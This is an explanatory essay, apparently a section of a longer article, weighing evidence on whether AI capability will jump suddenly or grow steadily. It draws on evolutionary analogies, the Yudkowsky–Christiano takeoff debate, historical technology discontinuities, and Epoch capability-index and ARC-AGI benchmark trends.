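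Frank applies this to networks of genes that regulate one another. Connections between genes correspond to parameters, past environments to training data, and new environments to test data. Many versions of a regulatory network may be equally fit in past environments but perform very differently in a new one.

A fitness landscape ranks genotypes by their performance in environments they have already met, as training loss ranks networks by their performance on training examples. A population on a fitness plateau may still drift towards genotypes that cope better with new conditions. That change would become visible only in a new environment, just as a grokking network's progress shows up only on held-out examples.

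Frank predicts that yeast, which has more complex gene regulation than most bacteria, should cope better with unfamiliar conditions, and that older regulatory circuits should generalise better than recent ones. The article presents no new data, and yeast and bacteria differ in so many ways that comparing them would provide only weak evidence. The theory also comes largely from gradient-based learning. Whitelam and colleagues' proof gives some reason to expect similar behaviour from small mutations, but genetic mutations are discrete and can have large effects. A better test would be to evolve simulated regulatory networks of different sizes to the same fitness and compare them in new environments.

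## What evolution and the benchmark record say about future jumps

Although the waiting times for crossing fitness valleys do not apply to training, human evolution might show that a small change in a mind can bring a very large gain in ability. Forecasters have argued about this for years because it affects whether the next level of AI would arrive gradually or all at once.

### From apes to humans

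Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is the best-known defender of the argument for a sudden jump. It has four steps:

1. The human and chimpanzee lines split six or seven million years ago. That is a short time in evolution, and selection can add only a limited number of genes in it.
2. Humans build nuclear plants and have landed on the Moon, although selection never favoured those skills directly. Chimpanzees do nothing comparable.
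3. A small change to an ape's brain therefore made it far more general.
4. A similar small change may exist for AI, in which case abilities would jump when someone finds it.

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. That difference, spread over roughly 250,000 generations, is an average growth of about 0.0004% per generation, so brain size shows no sudden jump. If there was a jump, it was in what a slightly better brain could achieve.

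Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor. If each neutron releases 0.99 new ones on average, a single neutron leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. At 1.01, the reaction can grow without limit. The builders came close to the threshold of 1 an hour before they crossed it, and the reactor was still producing hardly any power.

A gradual change in design can therefore have a sudden effect. The fourth step also requires that AI has such a threshold and has not yet crossed it. Human evolution shows at most that there was one on the path evolution took.

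### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that progress will probably be more continuous, because someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a powerful system first. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than world output has ever grown.

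His reply to the evolutionary argument is that evolution gradually changes the traits it selects for, but other traits can change quickly as a side effect. For most of the history of life, evolution did not select for general intelligence or culture. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more steadily.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that it is unclear whether humans were far ahead of earlier hominids in short-term physical and social success, which is what evolution selects for. If they were not, direct selection for human-like success could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

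*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that evolution moves in small steps, so if it produced a rapid change, the landscape of intelligence must have steep places. A method that looks for improvements is more likely to find them than one that wanders. The post adds that AI researchers, like evolution, do not select for intelligence directly; they use narrow tests instead.

The objection about proxies is the stronger of the two. Evolution's steps look rapid only on a geological scale, and a commenter on the post points out that selection may have started late and then made steady progress. The human case would then be weak evidence about the landscape in either direction.

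### Why other animals have so little culture

Christiano's reply would be stronger if chimpanzees could have evolved culture easily under the right selection. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines this by separating cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching, from general cognitive skills and social skills. Chimpanzees are good at many general and social tasks, but no animal except humans has anything close to a simple language.

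Culture may be of little use until animals copy one another accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through

1 / (1 − p)

individuals on average, counting the inventor. That is 10 individuals at an accuracy of 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Steady improvement in copying would then have a small effect for a long time and a large one later, even if selection had favoured culture throughout. This explanation supports Yudkowsky.

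Another explanation supports Christiano. Language needs a speaker and a listener, so the first animal with a talent for it gains almost nothing. Because selection acts mainly on individuals, it could fail to produce a skill that would greatly benefit the group, whereas a developer who wanted the skill could train speaker and listener together.

The post gives a 40% probability to the first explanation, 45% to the second and 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve quickly. It also gives 50% to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt under constant selection for culture, and 30% to the claim that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. Researchers have overlooked good ideas before, as when the field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in 1969.

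If the two claims were independent, the probability that both hold would be 15%. These are rough personal estimates. If Christiano's reply fails, that removes one reason to expect AI not to jump, but it doesn't establish that AI will.

### Pope on cultural transmission

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the human jump had a specific cause, which AI development does not share:

1. Animals learn during their lives, but nearly everything they learn disappears when they die.
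2. Humans began to pass on part of their learning through language and teaching.
3. Learning within a lifetime is much faster than genetic change, so progress sped up enormously once knowledge could accumulate.
4. AI developers do not discard learning on that scale, so no similar reserve is waiting for release.

Pope illustrates the third step by assuming that a brain makes two updates per second. The brain would then make about 1.3 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection would make one. If only one brain update in 10,000 reached the next generation, culture would still advance more than 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI developers put most of their computation into training one large model on text that already contains much of human culture.

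This account fits the timing well, because people with brains much like ours lived 100,000 years ago, long before farming, writing and science. The calculation is less reliable, because it counts updates without measuring how much useful knowledge each one adds.

The fourth step is also only partly true of language models in use. What a model works out in one conversation is usually lost when the conversation ends, unless developers put it back into training. Nobody knows how much keeping it would help. Pope accepts that AI could advance very fast for other reasons, for instance if AI systems speed up AI research or gather their own training data.

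### Byrnes's answer

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope leaves out most of what makes knowledge grow. Progress needs new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and the ability to keep building on them. Pope covers the supply and transmission of ideas, where language models already resemble humans, but says little about how good ideas are selected and built upon.

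The chess program AlphaZero had all three because the rules of chess gave it unlimited correct feedback. A proof checker can do the same for formal mathematics. But human mathematicians built their subject without proof checkers. They judged whether ideas made sense, an ability Byrnes calls discernment, and got better at it as they went. No program can provide perfect feedback in economics, law or military strategy, so an AI system would also need discernment to progress on its own in those fields.

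Discernment would provide a signal for reinforcement learning where no verifiable reward exists. If an AI system acquired it for every subject at once, many separate plateaus could end together, producing a broad jump. Pope's account of culture does not rule this out.

Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not yet have the full combination to any significant degree, but warned that this judgment could soon be out of date. He expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. He gives no way to measure discernment, so readers cannot tell from the essay how close a given model is or whether the last part of the improvement would matter most.

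Byrnes prefers a story about a designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and leaves. When she returns, people with the same kind of brain have built cities and computers. Ev stands for AI programmers, and learning during a human life stands for training. The story shows that ability can grow long after a design is final, but it gives no estimate of how fast, because human progress depended on many generations and, later, on billions of people.

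### Selective breeding

Dog breeding is a closer match than natural selection in one respect. Breeders decide which traits lead to offspring, and AI developers decide which text and rewards a model learns from. A standard formula in genetics gives the expected change per generation:

change in offspring = heritability × advantage of the chosen parents

If heritability is 0.3 and the chosen parents score 10 points above average, their offspring should score about 3 points above average. Constant selection for a trait that depends on many genes therefore tends to produce steady gains. This supports Christiano's view of abilities that developers measure and target.

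The analogy with breeding is weaker for abilities that nobody measures, since these can change as a side effect. Breeders also have to wait for useful variation, while gradient descent can adjust every weight at each step. But breeders can't select for a trait that no animal shows, much as reinforcement learning gets no signal when every attempt fails.

### Inventions as leaps

AI research is a kind of search, in which people try designs and keep the ones that work. Some commentators argue that this search cannot move in small steps. Evolution can turn one organism into another through a series of working intermediates, and training can move gradually from one set of weights to another, but the aeroplane was not invented by slowly modifying carriages. If the next important AI design also comes from an unrelated line of work, they argue, people will not be able to predict it from a smooth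 trend in today's systems.

A leap in design does not always cause a leap in performance. Suppose an established technology improves by 5% a year, and a new one starts half as good but improves by 30% a year. The new one catches up after a little over three years. At that point, the growth rate of the best available performance rises from 5% to 30%, but performance itself does not jump. Early cars, for example, were only slightly better than horses when people began to switch.

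This pattern depends on the new technology starting out worse and improving in public. If developers perfect it in secret, or if its first working version is already far ahead, outsiders see a jump, as they did with the first atomic bomb.

Within an established design, small changes can add up to a lot. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, 21 improvements cut the training time by a factor of 15, so each removed about 12% of the remaining time on average. Even the transformer had important precursors, including attention, its central component, which had been used for translation for about three years. These cases make steady progress plausible, but they do not show that every future design will have such a long public history.

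### Evolution-like statistics in AI designs

Spiro (2026) claims in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* that AI designs follow the same statistical laws as living things. The preprint compares 935 experiments from 161 machine learning publications with studies of mutations in viruses, yeast, flies and other organisms.

In these experiments, called ablations, researchers remove or change one component of a model and measure the effect. Spiro treats each change as a mutation and defines its fitness effect as

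Δ = (score after the change − original score) / |original score|

When researchers removed a whole component, performance fell in 68% of the 568 cases, changed little in 19% and improved in 13%. In the organisms used for comparison, only about 3% to 5% of mutations were beneficial. Spiro attributes the higher share of beneficial changes in AI to researchers choosing changes they believe may help, and the similar overall shape of the distributions to a shared type of fitness landscape.

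The definition of mutation makes the data unsuitable for testing whether inventions are leaps. Removing a component from a finished model shows how much the model depends on it, but not how researchers found the component or how much better the model was than its predecessors. The data also doesn't include the step from older networks to the transformer as a mutation.

The fitness measure also depends on how a paper reports its results. If removing a component lowers accuracy from 98% to 96%, the relative change in accuracy is about 2%, but the error rate rises from 2% to 4%, a relative change of 100%.

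The share of beneficial changes depends on how Spiro collected the data. None of the 140 experiments gathered by hand improved the model, compared with 15.3% of those that a language model extracted automatically. Spiro attributes this to the hand-gathered set containing only removals, but the type of change cannot explain the difference. About 74 of the 568 removals in the full data were beneficial, and all of these came from the automatic set, where they made up about 17% of removals.

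The biological evidence is weaker still. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the organisms. For the others, including the two closest matches in shape, the fruit fly and yeast, Spiro generated artificial samples from published summaries. Spiro also writes that the AI value of a parameter describing the harmful changes lies within the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but that value is 0.65. Software tests that deliberately change lines of code produce a similar distribution, so the shape may be common to all systems with many interdependent parts.

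Spiro also counted 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024, with peaks of 16 in 2017 and 19 in 2021. He interprets this as long periods of little change interrupted by bursts. But the other years averaged about eight each, and the count does not measure how much each architecture improved performance.

Spiro lists 14 features, including attention, that different groups invented three to five times. If that is right, an important idea does not depend on a single discoverer, so researchers may be less likely to overlook it for long. But researchers read one another's work, so the inventions may not have been independent, and Spiro treats the counts as upper limits.

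### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of technology. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. In computer chess, for example, one series of ratings shows a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Jumps worth more than ten years were rare. AI Impacts had confirmed about five of them when its search was still incomplete.

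This count leaves out measures that start at zero. The first scooter of a new model, for example, is an infinite jump in the number of such scooters, but not an important one. AI Impacts argues that an important new ability would normally also show up in a broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to make a profit.

A low rate of jumps across all technologies is weak evidence about AI if AI has unusual features. AI Impacts reviewed several possible features, such as intelligence depending on one simple algorithm, and found none convincing, though it regards the question as open.

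AI that speeds up AI research could create a feedback loop, causing very fast growth without any single jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map arguments about AI risk, summarises how four positions combine feedback loops and jumps.

| Position | Jump around human-level AI | AI speeds up its own progress explosively | World economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Growth accelerates without any slower doublings first |
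| Christiano | No | Yes | Growth accelerates, with doublings of about a year on the way |
| Robin Hanson, economist | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months |
| Sceptics | No | No | Doubles every few years or more slowly |

The same post links the chance of a jump to the number of breakthroughs still needed. If two equally large ones remain, the last closes half the distance, but if 50 remain, it closes only 2%. The breakthroughs may also be unequal. For example, an emulation of a human brain that is 99% complete might do almost nothing useful until someone adds the final part. The post leaves open how many breakthroughs remain, and even how to define one precisely.

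### A steady index and sudden scores

AI's own record of progress is short. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score on this index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. An update with data to September 2026 puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

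By AI Impacts' measure, this was a change of pace, not a jump. The rate rose 90% to 15 points a year, so it had been about 8 points a year before. By September 2026, the best score was about 17 points above the old trend. That lead equals two years of progress at the old rate, but it took more than two years to build.

Scores on single benchmarks have risen much more suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments function, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% for the models available when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

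On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which included features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The 37-point increase over 62.7% came from the software around the model, so 62.7% is the appropriate figure for measuring progress since March.

Steady general progress can produce sudden scores on individual tests. Let C be a model's overall capability and D the difficulty of a benchmark, and suppose

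score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4(C − D)))

The table uses invented benchmarks with difficulties of 145, 155 and 165, while capability rises by exactly 15 points a year.

| Month | Capability | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 145 | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 8 | 150 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 12 | 155 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 16 | 160 | 100% | 88% | 12% |
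| 20 | 165 | 100% | 98% | 50% |
| 24 | 170 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Scores on each benchmark stay near zero, rise from 12% to 88% in eight months and then flatten out. Test designers strengthen this pattern because they choose tasks that current models fail, then replace a test when models have nearly solved it. Scores on a new benchmark are therefore likely to start in the flat stretch near zero.

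Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about half a year. If the same steady progress produced this rise, the benchmark's curve would have to be roughly twice as steep as those in the table. That is possible, but developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks after the test came out, and the scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Plateaus that ended with a new method

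Reasoning models are the clearest recent case of people ending a plateau by changing the method. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. On the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, the scores of OpenAI's best models rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 75.7% for o3, a reasoning model.

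Someone who extended the earlier curve would have expected many more years of low scores. But the curve was based on one way of building and using models, so it could not be used to predict the results of another.

The result does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the tested version of o3 had trained on part of the benchmark's public examples and used far more computation per puzzle than earlier models. It also does not show whether reinforcement learning created new abilities or made rare successes reliable, because the plateau was in the score that users see.

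The change looks much less dramatic on Epoch's index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 142.3 in December 2024, an average gain of about 9 points a year. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The new method contributed to faster growth, but no single leap on the index was comparable to the one on the puzzles.

Even its contribution to the acceleration is uncertain. The break that Epoch estimates in April 2024 came several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and Bengio and colleagues date the growing importance of methods applied after pre-training to January 2025. That estimate can easily be off by some months, and developers were also improving data and software during that time.

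### What forecasters can infer

A score near zero on a new benchmark is weak evidence that success is far away. In the table above, the score on the hard benchmark still rounds to zero in month 8 but reaches 88% sixteen months later. Results on easier tests of the same skill are more informative, and so is the probability a model assigns to correct answers.

The index supports cautious forecasts over a year or so. At 14 or 15 points a year, it would rise from 167 in September 2026 to about 182 a year later. It would reach 175 if growth fell back to 8 points a year, and about 195 if growth accelerated by another 90%. These last two forecasts differ by about 20 points, which is more than a normal year's progress, and a single change of pace is too little evidence to estimate how often such changes happen.

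If each of 100 independent benchmarks had a 2% chance of a sudden jump in a given year, the chance of at least one jump would be 87%. A forecaster can therefore expect sudden jumps on some benchmarks without expecting one on any particular benchmark or in AI as a whole.

Human evolution cannot supply the missing probability, because it is a single case and only a species that had gone through such a change could ask about it. It does show that steady improvement can have sudden consequences, so AI's effects on the world may be sudden even if the index rises smoothly. For example, a system may be of little use for a job until it is reliable enough to work without supervision.

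Forecasts of a jump are easier to check if they name a measure and a size in advance. A jump worth ten years of progress, which AI Impacts found to be rare, would now be about 150 points on Epoch's index. In Epoch's figures for GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose by at most about 17 points between one date and the next, so no single release since GPT-4 can have raised it by more than that.
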